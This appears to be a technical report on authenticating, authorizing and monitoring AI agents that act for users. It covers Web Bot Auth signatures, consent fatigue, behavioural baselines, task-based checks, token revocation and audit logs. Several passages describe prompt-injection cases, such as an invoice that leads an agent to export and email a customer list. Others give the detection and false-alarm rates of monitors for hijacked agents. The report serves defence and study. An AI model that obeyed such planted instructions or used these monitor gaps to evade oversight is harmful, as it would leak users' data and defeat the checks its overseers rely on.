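The "sub" field can name only one user, but an agent in a group chat may answer several. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it might reveal salaries to everyone in the channel.

The cautious solution is to give the agent only the permissions that all members share. Suppose Dana can see every customer, one colleague can see only German customers, and another only French ones. If no customer belongs to both countries, there is no customer all three can see, so the agent can't answer any questions about customers. Using Dana's permissions would let the agent answer, but it would show each colleague customers they aren't allowed to see.

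South suggests finer controls based on the attributes of each user and each piece of data. A company could build such a system, but South found no widely used protocol that supports shared agents. The system would also have to handle changes in membership, because a colleague who joins the channel later may be able to read everything the agent has already written there, including answers that were safe to show the original members.

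### Users who approve without reading

Delegation depends on the user's approval, and users don't always read what they approve. South imagines a marketing analyst who asks an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks. The agent turns this into hundreds of separate changes within seconds. Approving 400 of them at five seconds each would take the analyst 33 minutes, and she would probably soon start clicking "allow" without reading. South calls this consent fatigue and argues that so many requests make the system less secure.

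One remedy is to approve limits instead of individual actions. The analyst might set a maximum budget and a list of campaigns, and the advertising service would enforce them. South and colleagues suggest letting users write such limits in plain language, which a language model would turn into formal rules for the user to review. For instance, a user could give an agent access to a project's folders except those with financial records.

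South and colleagues prefer rules about resources, such as folders and databases, to rules about tasks. A computer can list folders and block access to them even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or follows someone else's. A rule such as "prepare the quarterly report" is much harder to enforce. But the model that writes the rules might overlook a financial folder, and a user who approves requests by reflex may approve the faulty rule too. The paper leaves testing how reliably models write these rules to later work.

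A service could also ask for approval only when an action looks risky. This reduces requests, but it depends on a risk score, with the same false alarms and missed attacks as at login. The scheme for identity assertions across companies avoids asking the user by letting the employer decide. That may suit routine work, but an employer that approves a travel agent in general doesn't know whether Dana wants to fly to Lisbon today.

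Kasselman and colleagues say that a user's click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization, and that the agent has to obtain approval through the authorization server. This is sensible, because an agent under prompt injection might describe an export of customer data as a routine backup. Another IETF draft lets the service require approval for a particular operation. The authorization server obtains the approval and issues a transaction token as evidence.

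The most promising approach is probably to have the user approve a set of limits in advance, and to ask for separate approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo. Someone still has to choose those actions, and if a company includes too many, its employees will start approving them by reflex as well.

### Agents that never ask for a token

An agent that works in Dana's browser session never contacts the authorization server, so its requests contain no "act" field, scope or separate expiry time. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's. The laboratory studies of typing and pointer movement suggest this is too pessimistic, but detecting an agent doesn't reveal what Dana allowed it to do.

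South proposes Web Bot Auth, which adds a cryptographic signature to an agent's web requests. The signature can show which agent platform sent a request, but it doesn't show that Dana approved the export or set any limits on it. A site would have to combine the signature with some form of delegation to learn both which platform sent the request and what Dana authorized.

Sites could encourage agents to use tokens by offering a good API and asking for extra confirmation before sensitive actions on their web pages. At present, agents often have more reason to use the browser session. Dana's session gives her agent all of her rights on a site without a further approval screen, while a token gives it fewer rights and takes more work to obtain. Sites without an API, such as Dana's expense site, don't offer the choice.

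## Signed requests: how an agent on the open web can prove what it is

An agent that files Dana's expenses through the expense site's web pages never asks for an access token, but it can still identify itself by signing its requests with Web Bot Auth. The IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), sets out the current version of Web Bot Auth.

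### The trouble with names and address lists

Many automated programs already identify themselves in the user agent string, but any program can send any string. An agent that runs in Chromium may also need to send an ordinary browser's string so that pages display properly.

A provider can also publish the network addresses of its servers. An address is harder to fake than a line of text, because the site's replies go to whoever holds it. But most providers rent their servers, and the cloud company may later assign an address to another customer. The provider also has to update its list whenever it adds or moves servers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, writes that a list of approved addresses can be out of date within a week.

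Even an accurate list of addresses may identify the wrong party. In August 2026, hrbrmstr traced 56 requests from an unfamiliar program that called itself "arwp-scanner" (*A Scanner Named ARWP*, 2026). The requests came from eight Microsoft addresses, all on a list that GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, publishes for the machines that run its customers' automated jobs. A search for the program's name led to an open-source project. The blogger knew which software had probably made the requests and whose machines it had used, but not who had started it.

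### How signing works

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of matching keys. The private key creates signatures and the public key can only check them, so a provider can publish its public key without letting anyone else sign. When Dana's cloud agent opens a page on the expense site, the process goes as follows:

1. The agent's provider has already published its public key at a fixed location on its own domain, here agents.example.
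2. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign. It has to include the site's domain, and it can add the path of the page and the method, which shows whether it is fetching a page or submitting a form.
3. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a code that identifies the key, and the provider's domain. It then signs all of this with the private key.
4. It sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of what the signature covers, and the provider's domain.
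5. The site fetches the public key from the provider's domain, unless it already has a recent copy.
6. The site checks the signature against the request it received and confirms that the signature has not expired. If both checks succeed, it can attribute the request to agents.example.

With the long codes shortened, the request might look like this:

```
GET /reports/new HTTP/1.1
Host: expenses.example
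Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796630400;expires=1796630460;
                 keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0...:
```

"@authority" is the site's domain, and the two times are one minute apart. If someone copied this request and sent it to Dana's bank, the check would fail, because the agent signed the expense site's domain and the bank would check the signature against its own domain. The check would also fail if someone changed the path to open a different page.

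Agents can also sign only the two domains, but then anyone who copies the signature can attach it to any other request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it doesn't check whether someone has already used a signature.

The signature doesn't protect the contents of a form unless the agent also signs a code calculated from them. Without that code, someone who intercepted Dana's claim for €40 could change it to €400 and the signature would still be valid. Encryption makes this difficult on the way to the site, but many sites receive their traffic through another company's servers, which decrypt it first.

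Because the signature doesn't depend on a network address, the provider can move its servers without asking sites to update their lists. It can also replace its key if it publishes the new one at the same location before withdrawing the old one.

### Company, product, copy or user

The signature in the example links the request to agents.example, but a site may want to know something more specific. An identifier can name at least four different things.

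| What the identifier names | Example | What could establish it | What the site could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | The provider of Dana's agent | A key on the company's domain | Block or limit everything the company sends |
| A software product | The provider's shopping agent, but not its search crawler | A separate key for each product | Admit the agent and block the crawler |
| A running copy | The copy now working for Dana in Virginia | A key held only by that copy | Stop one copy without affecting the others |
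| A user | Dana | A login or an access token | Apply Dana's own permissions |

Under the working group's charter, published in IETF's *WG Action*, Web Bot Auth covers programs that want to identify themselves as part of a company or product. Meunier and Major advise a provider with two agents to give them separate keys if it wants sites to tell them apart. Many of a provider's customers may still share a key. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents for other companies, signs all its browser traffic with one key, although Rijo reports that Amazon plans keys for individual customers.

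An OAuth client identifier may name either a product or a single copy of it. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes that software identify itself to a login system with a web address where the system can read the software's details. However, every copy of Dana's agent could give the same address.

The OAuth and workload identity groups discussed this in a joint session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that people have sometimes been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and one instance of it. She gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, and says that what the service dealing with the subagent needs to know depends on why it wants the identity.

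The choice matters if a planted instruction takes over Dana's agent. With an identifier for the product, the expense site could block only every customer's agent or none. An identifier for her copy would let the site block that copy alone, but the site might have to track millions of copies, some of which would exist for only a few minutes.

Inside a company, workload identity can solve this. A workload is a running piece of software, which for Kasselman can be anything from a basic batch job to a complex AI agent. The company's systems give each workload an identity tied to a cryptographic key, as a certificate or a signed token. If Dana's employer ran two copies of her agent, the sales database could tell them apart and refuse one. The database can rely on these identities because the employer's own systems issue them, but an outside shop would have no particular reason to trust those systems.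 According to IETF meeting notes, the workload identity group was still revising its draft on these credentials in July 2026 and hoped to finish before November.

Identifying the user raises privacy problems. Meunier and Major deliberately leave it out, warning that a key tied to one person could let sites track that person. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. An airline site might learn that someone wants a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She adds that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. For example, a newspaper could confirm that an agent works for a subscriber without learning which one.

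Cloudflare now offers something in between, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking its other users (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Such an identifier doesn't have to contain Dana's name, but if every site received the same one, the sites could combine their records of what her agent did.

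### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key for a public key published at agents.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it. If a planted instruction leads Dana's agent to submit a false expense claim, the agent will still sign the request.

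Adding more signatures doesn't show who authorized whom. Dana's agent might come from one company and its cloud browser from another, and both could sign the same request. The site could then confirm that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had authorized the browser to act for it, or whether Dana had authorized either of them.

Anyone who steals the provider's private key can sign as the provider, and the draft has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The provider can only remove the matching public key from its domain and wait for sites to refresh their copies. In the draft's sample directory, sites may keep a copy for a day. If the expense site fetched its copy just before the provider removed the key at 9:00 on Monday, it could accept signatures made with the stolen key until almost 9:00 on Tuesday.

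Sites also have to store keys carefully. According to meeting minutes from the IETF (2025), Jonathan Hoyland warned in November 2025 that anyone can host another party's public key at their own address. This doesn't let them sign as that party, but it could confuse a site about whose key it is. A more serious attack is possible if a site keeps all the keys it has fetched in one list. An attacker could publish a key on its own domain and use it to sign a request that names agents.example. The site would find the key in its list and attribute the request to the wrong company. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the address it came from.

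A dishonest operator can drop a domain with a bad reputation and start again with a new one. A site therefore has little reason to trust a signature from an unknown domain until it has some experience of that domain or finds it on a list it trusts. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of each agent, including its purpose and how many requests to expect. This would help sites notice when an honest operator's agent malfunctions, but a dishonest operator could publish a false description.

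Most requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of who sent the request, which could be a person, an agent or an attacker. A site looking for unsigned agents still has to rely on behaviour and browser properties.

### Agents on the user's own device

A provider can keep a cloud agent's private key on its own servers, out of its customers' reach. A local agent runs on a machine that the provider doesn't control, which makes the key much harder to protect. If every copy of the software contained the same key, anyone who installed it could extract the key and use it to sign requests from any program.

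Each copy could create its own key instead. The provider would then have to vouch for every copy, and sites could use the key to recognize Dana wherever her agent went. Alternatively, the provider could keep the key and sign requests remotely, but it would learn which sites her agent visits. It also could not easily tell whether a request came from its agent or from another program on her laptop.

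Running the agent in Dana's own browser also complicates signing, because her requests and the agent's share a session. The browser would have to sign only the requests the agent caused, and one click can trigger dozens of requests for images and scripts.

OAuth's web-address method has a similar gap. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, explains that older automatic registration gives a login system no real link to the software's developer, and presents control of a web domain as better evidence of that link. But he lists desktop apps among the problems the method does not solve. Cloudflare's November proposals also focus on agents hosted away from the user's device.

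*Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing another approach, a protocol called PACT that verifies legitimate traffic without tracking users. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) describes it as covering access by both people and AI agents, which could spare Dana's local agent from being blocked as a bot. But if PACT verifies people and agents in the same way, the expense site still won't be able to distinguish Dana's claims from the agent's.

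A site can't yet count on every agent to identify itself. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that services check signatures where agents provide them and limit risky actions no matter who requests them. For example, a bank could cap the size of a payment or ask the customer to confirm it. These limits are more dependable than a rule that applies only to known agents, because they would also apply to a local agent that the bank had mistaken for its customer.

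### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026, several large companies had begun to use Web Bot Auth, mostly for agents on their own servers.

| Company | Role | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs | Requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Google | Signs | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Signs | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore |
| Meta | Signs | A small number of requests from its Muse assistant and a search crawler |
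| Cloudflare | Checks | Traffic across its network, from operators that have registered their keys |
| DataDome | Checks | Meta's signed requests, for customers of its bot detection |

Rijo adds that the web host Vercel, the shopping platform Shopify and the login company Stytch have released support for the method. A Google employee co-wrote the draft, but the company still advises sites to check network addresses first and treat signatures as supplementary.

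Meta has not announced that its agents sign requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) relies on Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed the signatures in traffic from about 12 October. Segura found that the number of signed requests was still relatively small and concluded that sites need other ways to recognize Meta's agents as well. He gave no percentage, and no one seems to have published the share of all agent requests that are signed.

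A signature helps an agent only on sites that accept it. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, compares its signed identity to a passport for this reason. Cloudflare filters traffic for so many sites that it has a large influence on what they accept. In August 2025 it introduced a category of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* distinguishes these from bots directed only by their owners. Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare planned to let its business customers set rules for the whole category.

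Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the method. On the same day in July 2025, it began accepting signatures for its list of verified bots and began testing a service that charges crawlers for access. Rijo notes that a site can't charge a crawler without identifying it.

### Card payments

Online shops have a particular reason to identify agents. Cloudflare argues that the shop usually bears the cost when a customer disputes an order that an agent placed. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare on two payment schemes, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, which Rijo says use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

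These signatures let a shop distinguish a recognized shopping agent from an unknown program before it accepts an order. But if Dana told her agent to spend at most €100 and it bought a €300 chair, a signature that only identified the agent wouldn't help the shop prove that she had agreed to the price. The payment scheme needs a separate record of her approval for that.

Payment doesn't always require identification either. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026 and made identity optional. That may be enough for a site that sells articles for a few cents, but a bank would need to know much more.

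### Progress towards a standard

Web Bot Auth's signature format became a published internet standard in February 2024. Cloudflare proposed using it to identify bots in May 2025, and the IETF approved a working group that October. In early November, several participants objected that the group had not yet defined the problem, according to IETF minutes. Brian Campbell suggested that it would take fewer resources to have both sides present certificates when they open a connection. Cloudflare's original proposal had included a version of that idea, but signatures are used far more, according to *web-bot-auth*, an online guide.

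The same guide lists a target of 30 April 2026 for sending the specifications to the IETF's steering group. The working group missed that date and adopted its first draft only on 1 September, more than a year after Cloudflare began checking signatures. Companies that have already built support may therefore have to change it. For example, the current draft uses a new format for the header that gives the provider's domain, although sites may still accept the old one.

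The draft also leaves delegation to other specifications, so the expense site still could not use the finished standard to check whether Dana had approved a claim. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition in November 2026 to take that problem to standards bodies, but Rijo reports that Cloudflare has not named the members.

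## Judging an agent against its own baseline

Once the sales database can reliably distinguish Dana from her agent, for example because the agent's token names both of them, it can stop recording the agent's logins in Dana's history. It can instead keep one history for Dana, one for the agent, and one for what the agent does when it works for Dana.

### The same logins with separate histories

In the mixed-history example, Dana had logged in 40 times from home and her agent 40 times from a cloud network. The home network accounted for 5% of all logins to the service and the cloud network for 2%. The service assigned a probability of 0.001 to any network missing from a history. The table shows the scores of four logins, first against the mixed history and then against separate histories.

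| Login | One mixed history | Separate histories |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, from home | 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05 |
| Her agent, from the cloud network | 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.02 ÷ 1 = 0.02 |
| A thief with Dana's password, from the cloud network | 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20 |
| Malware on Dana's laptop with a copy of the agent's key | 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50 |

With the mixed history, the thief scored lower than Dana did at home. With separate histories, the thief scores 400 times as high as she does, as before she had an agent. A login from Virginia is now normal for the agent but anomalous for Dana, and one from her home network is anomalous for the agent, which only runs in Virginia. The travel rules can also stop comparing Dana's location with the agent's.

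This works only if a thief can't choose which history applies. If the database compared every login from a cloud network with the agent's history, the thief's login would also score 0.02. Sorting by mouse movements has the same weakness, because a thief can use an agent. The database needs proof that is hard to copy, such as a signature made with the agent's own key.

When an agent serves several people, its history with each person matters. Suppose a team's agent has done 100 jobs for Dana and 100 for a colleague in finance. Forty of the colleague's jobs were exports, and none of Dana's were. Exports make up 5% of all agents' jobs at this service. A new export for Dana gets an unremarkable score of 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 against the agent's whole history, but a score of 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50 against the agent's history with Dana.

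The drawback is that each history contains less data. In the Telenor study, the method needed four to eight earlier logins, depending on the attacker. A user who runs the agent every day would reach that number within about a week, but one who runs it once a month would need up to eight months.

### Three questions about one export

A service or employer that monitors an agent may want to know whether the agent is the one it claims to be, whether it is behaving as it usually does, and whether it is doing what the user asked.

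Suppose Dana's agent exports the customer list every Monday at 9:00 for a sales report. One Monday she tells it to skip the report and file her invoices. An invoice contains hidden instructions to export the list and email it to an outside address, and the agent follows them at 9:00.

The sales database receives an export request with a valid token and proof that the sender holds the agent's key, so the request comes from the right agent. It matches the requests from earlier Mondays in time, size and network, so the agent is behaving as usual, but Dana didn't ask for the export.

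| Export | Is it the agent it claims to be? | Is it behaving as usual? | Did Dana ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Monday export for her report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A one-off export because the company is changing databases | Yes | No | Yes |
| An attempt by a thief who has Dana's password but not the agent's key | No | No | No |
| The export ordered by the invoice | Yes | Yes | No |

A baseline raises a false alarm about the change of databases and misses the invoice attack. Researchers have shown that such attacks work on real products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes one against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a single email made the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything.

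The database can identify the agent from the token and compare its behavior with its history, but it can't check whether the export follows Dana's instructions because it never receives them. The agent's provider has those instructions, and her employer may too, so one of them usually has to run that check.

### Microsoft's detections for agents

Microsoft sells a version of its risk monitoring for agents that companies register on its Agent ID platform. The monitoring builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and has six detections, any of which can mark the agent as risky.

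| Detection | What sets it off | What it may mean, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually use | An attacker is looking for sensitive data |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | An attacker is using automation |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it isn't authorized to use | An attacker is trying a stolen token elsewhere |
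| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user whom the system already considers risky | An attacker is exploiting the agent through a stolen user account |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches a known attack pattern | A known type of attack |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator has confirmed a compromise | The agent is compromised |

Of the six detections, only unfamiliar access and sign-in spikes clearly depend on the agent's own history. All six run offline, so they mark an agent as risky only after the activity has happened.

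The agent then appears in a report with its risk level and the person responsible for it, if the company has named one. An administrator can dismiss the risk, mark the agent as safe, or disable it, which prevents it from signing in to any connected application. If the administrator confirms a compromise, the agent's risk level rises to high, but this blocks the agent only if the company has set up a separate access policy to block high-risk agents. Microsoft describes the detections and the policy as inseparable because without the policy, a company detects risk but does nothing about it.

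The export the agent ran on Monday, following instructions in the invoice, would probably not set off any of the behavioural detections. The agent used a familiar database, signed in no more than usual and had permission to export. A new project, however, could set off the alert for unfamiliar resources. Failed attempts are also weak evidence of an attack, since Sophos found that harmless agents routinely try one blocked method after another.

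The risky-user rule is a useful check on the pair, but it can also extend a mistake about the user to her agent. If Dana lets another agent log in from Virginia with her password, a travel rule could mark her as risky, and her properly registered agent could then be marked risky because it works for her. The blocking policy would leave legitimate agents unaffected, as Microsoft says it does, only if those agents never did anything unusual. Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for these detections.

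### How well baselines work for software

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested baselines for individual people, devices and software services in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The company had 200 people, 23 services and about 415,000 events a day. The baselines flagged actions that were new for a person or service and volumes far from their usual level. They detected 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, they detected 7%.

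Combining the baselines with rules adjusted to the company, and linking alerts about related accounts, raised that to 71%. The combined system had missed thefts that showed up only as unusually large volumes in a single log. Canale added narrower baselines for the rows each account read from each table at each hour, and for the amount of data each copying job moved. These caught 29 of 39 such thefts without adding false alarms. The hour mattered because nightly backups also move a lot of data.

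Canale designed those extra baselines after seeing which attacks the system had missed, so the figure of 29 somewhat overstates their performance. The simulation also had unusually complete logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors for new behaviour raised 32,000 alerts a day.

Agents that follow a fixed procedure are easier to model. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned the normal order of tool calls (an agent's requests to outside software) for two agents, one directing patients to hospital departments and one submitting purchase requests. It also learned conditions for each step, such as which symptoms lead to which department. With its best language model, it reached F1 scores of 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. The reported figures imply false alarms on about 3% and 7% of normal runs. In a separate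 test at a technology company, it found 132 of 140 planted departures from an agent's usual sequence.

A security team could reasonably use such a baseline for the purchasing agent because its steps vary little. Dana's agent might file expenses today and plan a conference tomorrow, so a new sequence of calls reveals much less about it.

### Comparing actions with the user's request

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compares a behavioural baseline with a check based on the user's task. Shavit works at Silverfort, which sells identity security. For the task check, a language model takes the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes a plan of the tools the agent should need, with limits on their use. It does this before the agent reads any outside material, so text planted in that material can't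 add to the plan. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in a few millionths of a second.

In one example, a user asked for a summary of an event and a list of who was invited. The plan allowed the agent to look up calendar entries and contacts. The event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the check blocked the email because the plan didn't include sending email.

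For the comparison, Shavit built long sessions for 12 simulated users from tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The baseline covered which tools the agent used, how its inputs varied and how much time passed between calls. Shavit set both methods to flag 5% of harmless calls. Flagging calls at random at that rate would have caught about 5% of the attacks.

| Attack | Caught by behavioural baselines | Caught by the task check |
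|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction takes over the agent | 7% to 12% | 76% |
| Another person takes over the session | 12% to 24% | 5% |

The task check can't detect a person who takes over Dana's session, because that person's requests become the task and the agent carries them out faithfully. The baseline does somewhat better because the intruder wants different things than Dana does. A company therefore needs both, although a baseline that misses three quarters of takeovers is weak protection by itself.

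The task check also interferes with legitimate work. In replays of recorded AgentDojo runs, its strictest version cut the share of successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version let the agent read the user's own data freely and ignored the order of steps. It let 4.3% of attacks reach their harmful step, blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks, and flagged 25% of them for blocking or review.

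The recordings came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Shavit tried the same attack on the newer GPT-5.2, the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, so the check had nothing to prevent. The reduction from 45.7% is therefore a poor guide to what the check would add today, though 20 runs of a known attack don't show that newer agents are immune.

Another option is to have a second language model check each action. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that checks whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of compromised AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were compromised, it would produce about two false alerts for every true one. Running on Llama 3.3, an older open model,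 it would produce about nine false alerts for every true one. On a second, synthetic benchmark, the Claude version had more than 17 false alerts for every true one.

The largest deployment with published results is at Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects employees' instructions to their agents and the agents' reasoning and tool calls. One language model screens each session, and another investigates suspicious ones using company policies and the tools' source code. After more than ten months, the system covered over 7,200 computers and 10,000 sessions a day.

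Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be real problems, 17% to be correct but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers, and 49% to be false. In a benchmark by the same team, the system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks and caught 28 of 42 attacks. The gap between zero and 49% is a good reason to distrust benchmark figures, though analysts can still manage when one alert in three is real. Many of the real problems were passwords or keys that employees had exposed by accident, so the 34% doesn't show how well the system catches hijacked agents.

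### New agents, changing tasks and model updates

A new agent has no baseline. In Shavit's tests, a detector that learned only from the current session did little better than chance when sessions had about 20 calls, but became useful at about 51. An agent that exists for five minutes to check addresses may never make that many calls. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current software for running agents doesn't keep behavioural baselines from one session to the next.

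A service could start by comparing a new agent with the average behaviour of all copies of the same product, then give more weight to the agent's own history as it grows. At first, Dana's agent would look suspicious only if it behaved differently from the other copies. But an unusual job would stand out more than it should, and an attack in the early days could become part of the agent's baseline.

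When an agent's tasks change, it often uses new tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on labelled examples of normal and hijacked agents, then hid the tools' names to simulate unfamiliar tools. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% when every tool was unfamiliar. The rate for another detector, trained with some names hidden, stayed between 5% and 7%. This suggests that developers can prepare a detector for new tools, although the second detector still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless runs.

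A model update can change an agent's behavior even when its key, user and task stay the same. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that raised an alarm whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending an email. The tests used harmless email tasks and 13 models. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, habitually consulted memory first, so the false-alarm rate depended on which model ran the agent. If Dana's provider switched to such a model overnight, her employer could receive many false alarms the next morning.

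The same model may behave differently after its provider changes the settings it runs with. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that these settings can affect which tools a model chooses. An agent's browser fingerprint can change too, and Wang and colleagues recorded several for ChatGPT Agent during their study. The fingerprint probably changed because OpenAI updated the agent.

An employer that runs its own agents can test a new version on familiar tasks before switching and use the results to start a new baseline. An employer that uses a commercial cloud agent depends on the provider to announce the change. Detectors built on language models can drift in the same way, so Uber fixes the versions of its detector's models and prompts and repeats its benchmark tests before changing either.

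### Limits that need no history

A fixed limit works from the agent's first request. Dana's employer could give the agent a token that can't delete records, let it export at most 100 customers' records a day, and cap it at two requests a second. None of these limits depends on what the agent did last week or which model runs it.

The limits don't show whether an export is legitimate, but they reduce the loss. If the database holds 100,000 customer records, the invoice attack would export 100 that day instead of all of them. An attacker who went unnoticed for 30 days could still take 3,000. If the agent can start other agents, the limit has to apply to all of them together, or ten agents could export 1,000 records a day.

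Limits also obstruct unusual but legitimate work. When the company changes databases, Dana will need approval for the full export. But she can find out the limit in advance, whereas she can't easily predict what will count as unusual against a baseline.

Rules that depend only on the type of action are much cruder. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied fixed rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, flagging certain types of action for approval. The rules flagged 70% of successful attacks and 29% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97% of attacks but also 79% of harmless runs, because attackers and customers both make payments. A customer who had to approve four out of five harmless tasks would soon stop reading the requests. A bank would do better to set a maximum amount and let small payments to known recipients through without approval.

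The sensible approach is to set the limits by how much loss the company could bear, and to use baselines and task checks to look for trouble below them. This limits the loss from a missed alert to a known amount.

### Ending a session already under way

An alert about Dana's agent is of little use if its token keeps working. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which Otsuka and colleagues describe, uses the OpenID Foundation's shared signals to end access before the token expires. For Dana's agent, the process could go as follows:

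1. The monitoring system reports suspicious activity to the company's login system.
2. The login system cancels the agent's refresh token.
3. It sends a notice to every service that has subscribed to such notices.
4. The sales database finds the agent's session, refuses further requests and stops any export still running.

The notice should identify the agent as well as Dana. If it named only her, the database would have to end her own session too.

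A delay in cutting off access matters more for an agent than for a person. In the simulation study *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), of the identity company Okta, considers a token with 60 seconds left when the login system withdraws access. In that time, a person sending one request a second could send 60 more, while an agent sending 100 a second could send 6,000. If the login system notified the service at once and the notice took five seconds to arrive, the agent could still send 500.

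A request limit of the kind South suggests, set at 50, would let the agent send at most 50 more requests. But an agent sending 100 requests a second would then have to renew its token twice a second.

The service could instead check the token with the login system each time the agent uses it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra delay as acceptable in most cases. That seems right for a large export, where a fraction of a second hardly matters, but less so for an agent that makes thousands of small requests.

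Parakhin's example measures the delay from when the login system withdraws access, but the company first has to detect the problem. At 50 requests a second, an agent sends 250 requests in the five seconds a notice takes to arrive, 15,000 while an analyst spends five minutes on an alert, and 180,000 in an hour, which is how often Uber's system collects data from laptops. Faster notices would therefore help little unless detection became faster too.

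Li and colleagues found that an exposed password or key had often already left the company by the time their system reported it. Uber therefore added a check that scans an employee's instructions before they reach the model and blocks any that appear to contain a credential. The check flagged 212 suspected credentials, of which 206 were real. Credentials are comparatively easy to recognize because many follow fixed patterns, but a request for the customer list looks the same whether Dana or a planted instruction prompted it. The company therefore has to limit the export or ask Dana to approve it first.

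## Audit logs: who did it, and who is answerable

If the customer list leaves Dana's company without permission, investigators will probably start with the sales database's audit log, which records who did what and when. They need to establish which party performed the export and which party authorized it, a task called attribution. Someone may also deny any part in it, which security specialists call repudiation. Non-repudiation means evidence strong enough to refute such a denial. NIST describes it as a core requirement for financial transactions and for sharing health information, and warns that agents undermine it when they run commands with a user's authority.

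An investigator may want to know which account made the request, which software sent it, who authorized it, and what instruction led to it. When only Dana used her account, the account name was a fair answer to every question except which software sent the request. Once an agent uses her account too, each question can have a different answer.

### Two log lines for the same export

If the agent impersonates Dana, the sales database might record the export like this:

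```
2026-12-07T08:00:12Z  account=dana
action=customers.export  records=100000
address=198.51.100.7  result=ok
```

The "Z" marks universal time, so it was just after nine in Berlin. Under delegation, the line could have two more fields:

```
2026-12-07T08:00:12Z  account=dana  actor=danas-agent
action=customers.export  records=100000
address=198.51.100.7  token=tk-7f3a  result=ok
```

| Question | Impersonation | Delegation |
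|---|---|---|
| Which account? | Dana's | Dana's |
| Which software? | No answer | Dana's agent |
| Who authorized it? | No answer, though the account name suggests Dana | A partial answer: the agent held a token to act for Dana |
| What instruction led to it? | No answer | No answer |

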